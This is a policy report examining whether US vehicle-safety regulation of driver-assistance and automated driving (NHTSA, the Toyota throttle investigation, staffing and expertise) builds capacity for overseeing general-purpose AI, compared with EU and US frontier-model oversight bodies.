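# Does Regulating Narrow AI Build Capacity for Overseeing General-Purpose AI? Evidence from Vehicle Safety

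## Vehicle safety law, general-purpose AI and what transfer means

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US federal agency that sets safety standards for motor vehicles, investigates defects in them and oversees recalls. For most of its history it dealt with brakes, tyres, seat belts and other hardware. Since the mid-2010s car makers have also sold software that steers and brakes while the driver supervises, and a few companies now run driverless taxis. NHTSA has investigated both, and both have led to recalls. It is therefore one of the first public bodies to have handled individual cases involving AI products that can kill people.

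Governments are now trying to oversee general-purpose AI, such as large language models, which one person may use both to draft a contract and to debug a program. The offices that do this work are mostly new and small. If the vehicle regulator's experience is useful to them, then a government that regulates AI in cars or credit scoring is also preparing to oversee general-purpose models. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) presents the US vehicle system as a role model for governing technologies that change quickly. But Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that policymakers designed their tools for systems with one task, and that many of the assumptions behind those tools fail for models that have no particular task.

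### How the United States regulates vehicles

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. It has amended the Act many times since, and the provisions now make up chapter 301 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (2023), with sections on standards, certification, notice of defects and remedies. Traffic crashes still killed an estimated 39,345 people in the US in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025).

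One half of the system consists of safety standards (formally Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards), which are binding performance requirements for vehicles or their parts. Some aim to prevent crashes, others to protect people during a crash or help them survive its aftermath. NHTSA, which issues the standards, estimates that they saved 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, an arrangement known as self-certification. The government checks vehicles only after they go on sale, when NHTSA tests them or when they develop problems on the road. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020), a company may not issue a certificate if reasonable care would have given it reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. A neighbouring section prohibits the sale of a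 vehicle that fails an applicable standard or has no certificate. In European countries, by contrast, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

Self-certification is awkward for software because a manufacturer can only certify against standards that exist. As of July 2025, the Congressional Research Service found no standardised way to evaluate the safety of the more advanced driving systems. Most driverless taxis met the federal standards by keeping their steering wheels and pedals, but meeting those standards is not evidence of how well the software drives.

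The other half of the system deals with safety defects, which can make a vehicle dangerous even if it meets every standard. The manufacturer must recall a vehicle with such a defect, notifying owners and fixing the fault for free, now often through a software update. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that the potential for serious harm is enough to require a recall, even if nobody has been hurt. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) screens complaints and data, opens investigations and monitors the recalls that follow.

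The centre says regulators need defect oversight as well as standards because standards take too long. NHTSA first asked in 1991 what safety standards electric vehicles might need, proposed one in 1998 and issued it in 2010. A company can rewrite driving software within days of spotting a problem, so any detailed standard for it would be out of date by the time it was issued. Regulators can still use defect oversight, because it requires no prior agreement on what the product should look like. This is a good account of how the system ought to work, but it includes no figures on how often defect oversight catches a software fault before somebody dies. An overseer of language models who was thinking of copying the system would want those figures first.

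Under the 1966 Act, NHTSA regulates the vehicle, while the states still license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set insurance rules. Federal law limits the states' power to set their own vehicle standards. The division between federal and state roles is fairly clear when a human drives an ordinary car.

### When the software is the driver

Engineers and regulators grade driving technology on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, which the engineering body SAE International maintains. Level 0 includes momentary aids such as automatic emergency braking. Level 1 adds sustained help with one part of driving, such as keeping a set distance from the car ahead. At Level 2, the car both steers and controls its speed while the human watches the road. Levels 0 to 2 all count as driver assistance, because the human remains the driver and must supervise.

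An automated driving system does the whole driving task within set conditions, with no human supervising. Level 4 systems already operate as taxis in parts of Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere, does not exist as a product. A Level 3 system drives itself in certain places or traffic conditions, but a human has to take over when it reaches its limits.

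The distinction affects who is responsible for a crash. If driver assistance was switched on, the manufacturer can argue that the driver should have been paying attention, and investigators have to ask whether the design made inattention likely. The manufacturer can't make that argument when the driving was automated. Automated driving also blurs the line between federal and state authority, because the vehicle, which NHTSA regulates, now does the driving, which states license. Much of the regulation so far has come from the states. By June 2025, 34 of them had passed laws on automated vehicles, and these differ on who needs a permit, whether a backup driver must sit in the car and whether a company may carry paying passengers or only test. If NHTSA adopted standards for automated driving, they could displace some of those state rules.

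### Task-specific and general-purpose AI

Task-specific AI is a system that its developers build and test for one defined task. Wang and colleagues describe the usual method, in which developers collect examples of the task with the right answers, then train the system to reproduce those answers, hoping it will also get new cases right. Credit scoring fits this description well, but driving fits it less neatly because a car has to act from moment to moment and there is seldom a single right answer. Driving systems still count as task-specific because everybody involved agrees on what they are for and can recognise at least the gross failures.

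General-purpose AI is a model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Developers train a language model largely by hiding words in large amounts of text and having the model fill them in, a method called self-supervision. To do this well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which turns out to be useful for work it wasn't specifically trained to do, such as working with contracts or computer code. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on the subject, similarly defines general-purpose models as those that have "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however their makers market them, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems.

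According to Wang and colleagues, a general-purpose model remains general-purpose when it is adapted to one job. If a car maker tuned a language model to control a vehicle, the result would be a general-purpose model inside a single-task product, and NHTSA would have jurisdiction over the product. Such cases will probably become common, but they do not give NHTSA oversight of the model itself, which might also be used to answer medical questions elsewhere.

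### Who oversees general-purpose AI in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office can demand technical documentation from a developer. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model directly, with access to the source code and help from independent experts. Where it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than 9 billion euros.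 For refusing information or access, the maximum fine is lower, at 1 percent or 7.5 million euros.

Evidence of how the office uses these powers is only beginning to appear. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and to use formal powers if those fail. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office nonetheless sent its first official requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, and that it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. By late November the Commission was pressing two of the leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, to say how many safety incidents had recently happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

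The US federal government has no comparable powers, but it does have a testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI is a division of the Commerce Department and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently. It evaluates models before release under agreements with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, alongside renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

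On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarises as a plan for agencies to work with industry on AI security. The order provides for a federal framework for the most capable models, but participation is voluntary, and the order does not require licensing or clearance before release (Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If Conner is right, companies are under more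 pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests, but that pressure depends on one administration's willingness to apply it.

CAISSI is struggling. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has also served as acting director since then. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and its officials now report informally to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there.

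The binding American rules come from the states. Congress has stalled on AI legislation, and Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states had increasingly regulated AI in the six months after Trump warned them not to. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's starts in 2027. New York opened a registration portal on 10 November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. A first fine would be less than 0.2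 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

So the division of labour that Congress settled for cars in 1966 does not exist for AI models. States are writing rules for the models themselves, which they mostly may not do for vehicles. This may be temporary, because all three state laws let developers meet certain duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard instead (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). Meanwhile, Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out its law to have effects across the country and abroad.

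### Capacity and authority

Legal authority is the power a statute gives a regulator. Regulatory capacity is whatever lets the regulator use that power well, and here it has four parts. Expertise means people who understand the product well enough to question the manufacturer's explanation. Information means a steady supply of facts about how products behave in use. Tools are working methods, such as a reporting form that yields comparable answers or a standard procedure for investigations. Resources are the money and staff positions needed for the other three.

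Political scientists use a wider concept called policy capacity. Xun Wu, M. Ramesh and Michael Howlett divide it into analytical, operational and political skills, and they distinguish between the skills of individuals, the skills of an organisation and features of the political system around them. The distinction between individuals and organisations matters a lot here, while political skills, such as winning support for a policy, matter less. An engineer who has investigated forty crashes can take that experience to another job. An investigations office works because complaints arrive at one desk, lawyers know what to request and somebody remembers the last case, and no single employee can take all of that with them when they leave. Some newer writing on AI is less exact. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) calls for stronger policy capacity without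 saying what it consists of, but usefully points out that no single law or technology programme amounts to readiness.

A regulator can have more authority than capacity, as the AI Office does, or the reverse. Christoph judged in May that the Office had far too few people for its mandate, and cited a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that its staff for supervising general-purpose models should grow to at least 160 by 2030. The Commission says it had the necessary structures and competencies in place by August, but gives no numbers. An open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised by Uuk, complained that the most demanding duties under the AI Act rest on developers' own declarations. It asked the EU to build the means to verify those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results.

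That sounds like self-certification, which in vehicle regulation relies heavily on the regulator's tools. NHTSA can take a car maker's word about a seat belt because the standard comes with a test procedure that a government laboratory can repeat. There is often no such procedure for checking a developer's declaration about a language model.

CAISSI has the opposite mismatch. Its agreements let government staff examine models before public release, which is better access than most regulators get, but it cannot compel a company to do anything. More expertise would help it test models but would not let it stop a release. Expertise borrowed from NHTSA cannot make up for the lack of a statute, because only a legislature can confer authority. Legislators might, however, use the 1966 Act as a template.

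### What counts as transfer

In this report, transfer occurs when an overseer of general-purpose AI does its work better or sooner because of what the regulation of narrow AI built. This is a counterfactual claim, so the test is whether the same overseer would have done its work worse or later if nobody had regulated AI in cars, credit or medicine. If not, there was no transfer, however similar the two regimes look.

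Many apparent cases of transfer fail this test. The AI Act lets the AI Office have a model recalled, much as car makers recall cars, but recalls were a familiar part of European consumer law long before anyone regulated driving software. The office can also accept binding commitments from a developer instead of taking further action. Christoph finds that this closely resembles a procedure in EU competition law, so vehicle regulation isn't needed to explain its origin.

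Christoph's analysis also includes a more convincing case from outside vehicle safety. The Commission officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, had spent years enforcing competition law. Within months of the new rules taking effect, they opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. These officials brought their experience with them, and a team of beginners would plausibly have started more slowly. But the example is not conclusive, because the team was also larger than the AI Office's, and size alone might explain the speed. The AI Office, without that background, also sent its first requests for information in three weeks, though such a request is a much lighter step than a formal proceeding.

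Evidence of transfer will always be indirect, because nobody can observe how AI oversight would have developed without NHTSA. The best evidence would be a specific link to vehicle regulation, such as an investigator who moved from vehicles to AI and changed how the new office worked, or an incident form whose categories come from crash reporting. It would also help if overseers with access to vehicle experience did visibly better than similar ones without it. Officials' remarks that cars offer "lessons" for AI are weak evidence, because people make such comparisons whether or not they learned anything from vehicle regulation.

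It also matters whether capacity transfers within a sector or across sectors. NHTSA's move from brakes to braking software was transfer within a sector. The agency worked under the same statute, dealt largely with the same manufacturers and was still trying to prevent crashes. An overseer of language models works under a different law, deals with different companies and tries to prevent harms such as fraud or cyberattacks, which leave no physical wreckage. Getting capacity from NHTSA to such an overseer is transfer across sectors, and success within a sector is only weak evidence about whether that would work. The car with a language model at the controls counts as within the sector, since NHTSA would still be regulating a vehicle.

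### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on transfer needs four claims to hold.

1. Regulating narrow AI builds capacity in the regulator that does it.
2. Part of that capacity does not depend on the domain.
3. Something carries that part to whoever oversees general-purpose AI.
4. The gain to that overseer exceeds the cost of obtaining it this way.

Each claim presupposes the ones before it, so moderate doubts compound. In an illustrative case, someone who gives the first claim a probability of 0.8, and each of the next three 0.8 if the earlier ones hold, would give the whole argument a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A person can therefore find every step likely and still have good reason to reject the conclusion.

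An agency can regulate for years and learn little. It might depend on manufacturers to interpret their own data, or lose its engineers to them as fast as it trains them. Evidence of either would count against the first premise, that regulating builds capacity. So would a finding that NHTSA's knowledge of software came mainly from universities and contractors, who would have had it anyway. The lack of an agreed method for evaluating advanced driving systems, roughly a decade after their development began, is only weak evidence against the premise, because a regulator can be good at investigating failures long before anyone knows how to certify that a system is safe.

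The GW Regulatory Studies Center and Wang and colleagues differ on whether part of the capacity is independent of the domain. The centre praises a structure in which broad oversight of defects backs up specific standards, and that structure is not specific to cars. Wang and colleagues list four ways in which general-purpose AI differs from the older kind: it is a poor target for regulation, it is hard to evaluate, it raises new legal concerns, and many companies share in building and deploying it. Their objection applies mainly to rules and tests, and has little bearing on an investigator's skill in getting straight answers from a reluctant company. Xavier, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic effects such as labour disruption. Defect investigators know a great deal about malfunctions, but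 their work is much less useful for malicious use, where a model does exactly what a criminal asks.

Either of two findings would weaken this premise. The first is that the methods stop working when there is no crash to investigate, for instance because nobody can say what the equivalent of a defect is. The second is that the methods that do transfer are so generic that any competent regulator of drugs or aircraft has them too. An AI overseer could then learn them from those fields, and regulating narrow AI would have added nothing.

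A carrier might be a person who changes jobs, a published method, a statute that legislators copy or a formal arrangement between agencies. If AI overseers had hired nobody from vehicle regulation and borrowed none of its documents, the third premise would fail, whatever NHTSA had learned. Transfer also depends on the condition of the receiving body. An office with no permanent director and a shrinking staff is badly placed to absorb anyone's experience, and a body that has stopped publishing cannot pass on what it does absorb. The state laws offer one route for transfer. They accept equivalent federal standards, so a federal rule that drew on vehicle practice could take effect in three states at once, but no such rule exists yet.

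Building oversight capacity through vehicle regulation should be compared with building the same capacity directly. Every NHTSA engineer who goes to advise an AI office is one fewer working on vehicle defects, in a country where tens of thousands of people die on the roads each year. Habits from crash investigation could also do harm if investigators keep looking for a single faulty part. The strongest evidence against the fourth premise would be a new overseer that became competent quickly by its own efforts, and the AI Office, with its early requests and its own scientific adviser, may yet provide it. Doubling CAISSI's budget would cost another $10 million a year, so the route through vehicle regulation has to supply something that this sum could not buy.

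## Expertise: from mechanical faults to electronics and driving software

NHTSA developed its expertise on machinery, much of which car makers then replaced with computers. How the agency handled the change is a test of whether expertise transfers within a sector, which should be easier than transferring it to general-purpose AI. If its skills did not carry over to computers in cars, there would be little reason to expect them to help with language models.

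The best-documented episode concerns unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Most of this account comes from the National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a 2012 review of NHTSA's record by a National Research Council committee at the agency's request.

### Toyota's electronic throttle

In an older car, a cable runs from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. An electronic throttle replaces the cable with sensors in the pedal, a computer and a small motor that opens the valve. Toyota introduced electronic throttles in the late 1990s and fitted them to the Camry and the Lexus ES from the 2002 model year. Some owners came to suspect that a fault in the electronics could open the throttle by itself.

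NHTSA already had a way of handling complaints about sudden acceleration. In the 1980s, owners of the Audi 5000 made 556 such complaints per 100,000 cars, against an average of 28 for all vehicles. ODI asked the Transportation Systems Center, a government research centre, to find out why. Many of the drivers had reported that their brakes failed just as the car took off. The centre's investigators could find no combination of faults that would cause both and leave no physical evidence, so they concluded that the drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. In 1989 the centre published a broader study, known as the Silver Book, which ODI used to set criteria for sorting complaints. If a car surged from a standstill or a low speed, the driver said the brakes had no effect, and nobody could find any damage, the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

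Between 2003 and 2006, ODI looked into four petitions from Toyota and Lexus owners, some of whom blamed the electronic throttle. It interviewed drivers, inspected cars and compared complaint rates. Each time it decided that pedal error was the likely cause.

In 2007 ODI's analysts noticed unusual complaints about cars that had kept accelerating at high speed for some time while their brakes gradually faded. Investigators found loose rubber floor mats on top of the carpeted ones and suspected that the rubber mats were trapping the accelerator pedal. The agency's test centre confirmed that a mat could trap the pedal, and found that pumping the brakes with the throttle open would use up the vacuum that assists them. Toyota recalled the mats, but in August 2009 a Lexus on loan from a dealer crashed near San Diego with a mat from another model under its pedal, killing four people. Toyota then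 recalled millions of vehicles, many to reshape the pedal, and in January 2010 it recalled a pedal component that could stick.

The floor mat case is good evidence that the older expertise still worked. Staff who knew what pedal error looked like could see that these complaints were different, and they found the cause. But the cause was a rubber mat, so the case provides little evidence about expertise in electronics. ODI had tested the electronic throttle only in a limited way, by feeding electrical signals into a Lexus and placing a strong magnet near its throttle and pedal sensors. The engine idled faster, but the throttle never opened wide. When members of Congress asked in early 2010 whether NHTSA had the technical capacity to investigate electronics, the agency had a plausible mechanical explanation but had not thoroughly examined whether an electronic fault was possible. It called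 in NASA, which had specialists in software, electronics and electromagnetic interference.

### What NASA examined and found

NASA's engineers first worked out how the Camry's throttle system guarded against failure. They then looked for faults that could get past these safeguards, and for signs that any had occurred on the road. They were left with two theoretical causes of a wide-open throttle. Two simultaneous faults in the pedal sensors might imitate a command from the driver, or a software fault in the main processor might open the throttle without the supervising processor detecting it.

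The sensor route had some physical basis. One pedal assembly, from a car whose owner had complained, contained a "tin whisker", a hair-like crystal that had grown between two contacts and let current leak across. High-power acceleration required a second fault as well, and both faults had to meet narrow electrical conditions. Otherwise the computer would log a fault code and reduce engine power. The engineers reasoned that for every car with an undetected pair of faults, there should have been many more with a single fault that the computer detected and dealers repaired under warranty. They found fewer such repairs than complaints of high-power acceleration, so double faults could not plausibly explain the complaints.

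That reasoning does not work for software, because a fault of this kind would leave no diagnostic code and nothing to repair. The engineers had to study the program itself, from a 2005 Camry. Toyota had let all the program's tasks share one large area of memory, which ruled out automated analysis and forced the team to inspect code by hand. They found no place where corrupting a single variable would make the car accelerate. But they could not devise a physical test for this failure, and they warned that no practical amount of testing can guarantee that software is free of faults. NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had described.

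Meanwhile NHTSA re-examined its own data. Staff searched 426,911 complaints by keyword, read the 19,269 that matched and found 9,701 that described some form of unintended acceleration. In more than two-thirds of the 5,512 with enough detail to judge, the car was stationary or moving at under 15 miles an hour.

NHTSA also investigated 58 Camry crashes using the cars' event data recorders, which store a few readings from around the moment of impact. Six crashes had no usable data, and 12 did not look like unintended acceleration. Of the other 40, one involved a trapped pedal, and investigators judged pedal error the most likely cause of the remaining 39. In 29 of those, the recorder showed no braking, and in six more it showed braking only in the last second or so. The brake readings are probably the best evidence in the controversy, since they do not depend on a frightened driver's memory.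 The accelerator readings are weaker, because a faulty pedal sensor could send false readings to the recorder as well as the engine.

### The critics' objections

NHTSA released the results in February 2011, and Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced that "there is no electronic-based cause for unintended, high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". NASA's engineers had been more careful, writing that the lack of proof against the throttle system "does not vindicate the system" (quoted in Kane, Liberman and colleagues, 2011, *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*).

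Kane and his co-authors worked for Safety Research & Strategies, a private firm that had followed the Toyota complaints since 2009. They questioned the independence of NASA's work, because the NHTSA officials who directed it had overseen the earlier Toyota investigations, and because NASA's team had no expert in engine management and relied on Toyota's engineers to explain the system. According to Kane and colleagues, NHTSA and NASA used the engineering firm Exponent's analysis of warranty claims to dismiss the tin whiskers. Toyota's lawyers had hired Exponent to defend the company against a class action. This objection is serious, because NASA's argument from frequencies depends on the warranty data. The critics also pointed out that NHTSA had blacked out many passages of the published reports, so outsiders could not repeat the work.

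They were also right that a failure can be very unlikely in any one car and still happen many times in a fleet of millions. NASA's finding concerned the likely cause of the complaints as a whole, so electronic failures could still have caused a few of them.

Some of the criticism was weaker. Kane and colleagues wrote that NASA never carried out a failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method that lists the ways each part can fail and the consequences. NASA did carry one out, and the National Academies committee reprinted part of it. The critics also relied on an analysis that found owners of Camrys with electronic throttles complained more often than owners of earlier Camrys, even before the press coverage. But NHTSA's testers had noticed that the accelerator pedal in the 2002 Camry felt somewhat like the brake pedal, and speculated that drivers might find the two harder to tell apart.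 If so, the change to electronics could have produced more complaints without any electronic fault.

Neither side could settle the matter by experiment. But the critics had a strong case that NHTSA was skilled at finding mechanical problems but had little idea what to do once it had inspected the mechanical parts and run a basic computer scan.

### The 2012 verdict and what came of it

The National Academies committee concluded that NHTSA had been justified in closing the investigation. The complaints, the crash recorder data and NASA's work all supported that decision, and NHTSA had had no technical reason to suspect the throttle electronics in the first place. But the committee also found it "troubling" that public concern had led to questions about electronics that NHTSA could not answer convincingly, CNNMoney reported in *U.S. auto safety agency NHTSA needs improvement* (2012).

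So the agency had probably reached the right answer, largely with methods from the mechanical era, but it lacked the expertise to show that the answer was right. An overseer needs that expertise as well as the right answer, because a regulator that clears a product and is not believed will face the same questions again after the next accident. It may also have to rely on another institution's reputation, as NHTSA relied on NASA's.

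The committee did not think NHTSA could fix this by hiring. Its chair, Louis Lanzerotti, told Claims Journal (2012) that it was unrealistic to expect the agency to employ people with all the specialised knowledge that vehicle electronics requires. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps a large staff of test pilots, inspectors and technical specialists in more than two dozen offices to certify new aircraft, but it still delegates much of the detailed checking to senior engineers who work for the manufacturers. In 2012 the committee saw no case for NHTSA to adopt the FAA's approach, though it thought that autonomous vehicles might one day justify doing so.

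It made six recommendations instead:

- take part in the industry's work on safety standards for electronics
- convene a standing panel of outside experts in software, systems engineering, human factors and electronic hardware, and consult it on defect investigations as well as rules and research
- review what ODI would need in order to investigate cars full of electronics
- make event data recorders common in new vehicles
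- study how drivers interact with new controls
- draw up a long-term strategy

Congress acted within months, but instead of creating the panel, it passed a law in July 2012 requiring NHTSA to set up an internal council on vehicle electronics and software. NHTSA's *Operations of the Council for Vehicle Electronics, Vehicle Software, and Emerging Technologies* (2017) lists 16 seats, all held by the agency's own senior officials, including the chief counsel and the director of the office that investigates odometer fraud. They met five or six times a year for up to two hours, and NHTSA described their role as coordination and advice. The same law also required the council to research lightweight plastics, which divided its attention. The report covers NHTSA's efforts to build expertise but mentions no standing panel of outsiders, so the agency had probably not convened one.

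The council arranged some useful training. A 2014 session covered ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, which fits the committee's first recommendation, and a 2016 session covered advanced steering. But two topics in about four years was slow, given how fast the industry was adding software.

Recruitment went worse. The 2012 law also created an honours programme that brought engineering and computer science students into the agency as interns, but none became full-time employees, partly because NHTSA could not match industry salaries. NHTSA argued that the programme still had some value, since the interns had done good work and might take its concern for safety into private companies. That may be true, but it would improve the companies' expertise rather than NHTSA's.

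A case from 2015 is more encouraging. Two security researchers broke into a Jeep Cherokee over the internet through its entertainment system and brought it to a halt on a busy highway. According to NHTSA's *Electronic Systems Performance in Passenger Motor Vehicles* (2015), the agency worked with the manufacturer to assess the risk, and the company recalled up to 1.4 million vehicles for a software patch. NHTSA had never handled anything like it, yet the ordinary recall process worked. But the agency depended on outsiders who chose to look for a flaw and publish what they found.

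### Which skills the regulator needs

In 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, began examining the skills needed to oversee automated transport. For its report *Automated Technologies* (2020), GAO interviewed 15 companies, research bodies, safety organisations and state or local authorities. It compared their answers with workforce planning at the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, and looked more closely at NHTSA and the agencies for trucking and rail.

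The interviewees most often named regulatory expertise, engineering, data analysis and cybersecurity. Regulatory expertise matters because old rules need rewriting. Nearly half of the 73 federal vehicle safety standards referred to a human driver. On engineering, an official from Pittsburgh, where companies test driverless cars, wanted regulators to employ programmers or software engineers who understand a vehicle's operating system. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body, suggested that NHTSA search crash-recorder data for patterns that might help prevent accidents, as the FAA already did for aircraft.

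The department had surveyed its staff in 2016 and 2020 and found gaps, including in regulatory expertise. But it had not sent the surveys to its statisticians, mathematicians or cybersecurity staff, and its workforce plan did not list cybersecurity among the skills that automation required. It also had not checked whether its attempts to close the 2016 gaps were working.

GAO recommended that the department identify its cybersecurity jobs, assess skill gaps in the occupations that oversee automation, measure progress in closing those gaps and provide training, and find out which recruitment methods worked. The department accepted three of the four recommendations in full and the one on measuring progress in part. All four are still open. In January 2026, more than five years later, the department told GAO that it had not yet assessed the skill gaps. It was waiting until it had a dedicated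 workforce planner and could not say when that would be.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 15 interviewees were not a representative sample, the department has about 55,000 employees, and GAO examined its planning without testing anyone's ability. NHTSA's engineers may be much more capable than the department's records indicate. But because the department has not found out what its specialists know, it will struggle to judge what it would lose by dismissing them.

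### The automation office and the 2025 cuts

NHTSA eventually built a specialist team for automated driving. The agency grew from around 600 employees to around 800 under President Biden and formed an office for automation safety as part of that growth, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*, which drew on *Washington Post* reporting. The team had about seven members, several of whom were new to the federal government.

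In February 2025 the Trump administration was cutting the federal workforce through the Department of Government Efficiency. Elon Musk led that effort while also running Tesla, whose cars NHTSA was investigating. Fortune (2025) reported that NHTSA had confirmed laying off 4 percent of its staff, which would be roughly 30 people. Three of them came from the automation team, Shakil wrote for Reuters, and the agency overall was losing about a tenth of its workforce through dismissals and buyouts.

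Musk had an obvious conflict of interest, but the dismissed employees told the *Post* they did not think they had been singled out for working on driverless cars. The cuts fell on probationary employees, and an agency's newest field tends to have the newest staff. If the employees were right, a regulator can lose nearly half of a specialist team without anyone intending to weaken oversight in that field.

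One of the dismissed engineers said that very few people in the federal government could adequately understand Tesla's safety case, the structured argument and evidence that its vehicles are safe enough, and that after the cuts the number was "almost nonexistent". Having just lost a job, the engineer may have been too pessimistic, but the team was already tiny, and four people can't closely follow every company developing automated driving.

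The agency has since shrunk much further. Its staff fell 30 percent, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). These figures cover all of NHTSA, so the automation team may have lost a larger or smaller share. Congress also gave the agency $23 million less for 2026 than the administration's already reduced request, which left little room to rebuild.

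### Knowledge in people, in procedures and on loan

Individuals' knowledge is the easiest kind for an agency to lose and also the easiest to move. An engineer who has learned to tell whether a car maker's evidence supports its claims could do similar work on a language model after some months of study, though the engineer's knowledge of cameras and braking distances would be of little use there. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who once advised NHTSA on automation, has since compared the errors of driverless cars with those of language models, so individuals can at least take ideas from one field to the other.

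An AI overseer that hoped to hire from NHTSA would find few people with the skills it could use most directly. Of the skills that GAO's interviewees named, these are software engineering, data analysis and cybersecurity, which NHTSA has either found hardest to recruit for or has not measured. NHTSA competes for security specialists with technology companies and now also with AI safety bodies.

Procedures last longer. After car designs changed in the 1990s, the Silver Book's tests of cruise control no longer applied, and ODI stopped citing them. But some twenty years after the book was published, ODI was still applying its criteria for spotting pedal error to cars with electronic throttles. The criteria lasted because drivers still confused the pedals, and the brakes were still separate from the throttle and strong enough to overcome the engine. The criteria cannot rely on either fact in automated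 driving, because no human presses the pedals and the same software decides when to accelerate and when to brake.

Only the general practice would carry over to an overseer of language models. Investigators write down the signs of a familiar cause, compare complaints with them, and follow up the ones that don't match. Suppose users report that an AI agent has deleted their files. Many of them will have given it unclear instructions, and an office that can recognise those cases quickly will have more time for the rest.

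A known danger of the practice is that it makes blaming the user easy. The National Academies committee accepted NHTSA's criteria but added that a finding of pedal error should not end the inquiry, because the car's design may have led the driver to the wrong pedal. An AI developer can similarly blame a badly worded prompt. The practice is worth learning, but an overseer would not need to learn it from a vehicle regulator, since doctors were sorting symptoms this way long before NHTSA existed.

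In the Toyota affair, NHTSA relied most on outside expertise. It had used such help since the Audi investigation, but only case by case, and in 2011 the department's Inspector General urged it to set up a systematic process for obtaining it. Even with outside help, someone at the agency has to know enough to frame the question, obtain the source code and notice if the answer relies on the manufacturer's own analysis. A regulator with too little expertise of its own can hire excellent engineers and still end up depending on the company it is investigating. The Toyota case comes uncomfortably close to this kind of dependence, which would count against the premise that regulating builds capacity.

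An overseer of general-purpose AI would find it harder to find independent experts to borrow. NASA did not make cars, but many of the people who best understand the largest models work for the companies that build them. The EU's AI Office can already call on independent experts to help it evaluate a model, and it did not need NHTSA's example to get that power. It could still learn from advice that NHTSA apparently did not take, which was to appoint a standing panel before a crisis, when there is time to check members for conflicts of interest and give them access to confidential material. If an AI overseer did this because of what happened over Toyota, it would be a real case of transfer, and an easy one, since the overseer would only have to read the committee's report, not hire anyone from NHTSA.

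## Access to data about failures

NASA's engineers could argue against double faults in Toyota's pedals only because dealers had kept records of warranty repairs. Borrowed experts can do little without such records, and the regulator has to learn that something has gone wrong before anyone calls them in. The manufacturer usually knows first. NHTSA has four main ways of finding out about failures: complaints from owners, regular reports from manufacturers, questions that companies must answer and, since 2021, a standing requirement that some companies report certain crashes.

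### Complaints, tyres and early warnings

Owners can complain to NHTSA, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the agency also learns of problems from dealers, police forces and online reports. Complaints take little effort to collect and can reveal faults that nobody was looking for, as they did when floor mats trapped accelerator pedals. But owners describe symptoms rather than causes, and someone who thinks a fault was a one-off may never report it.

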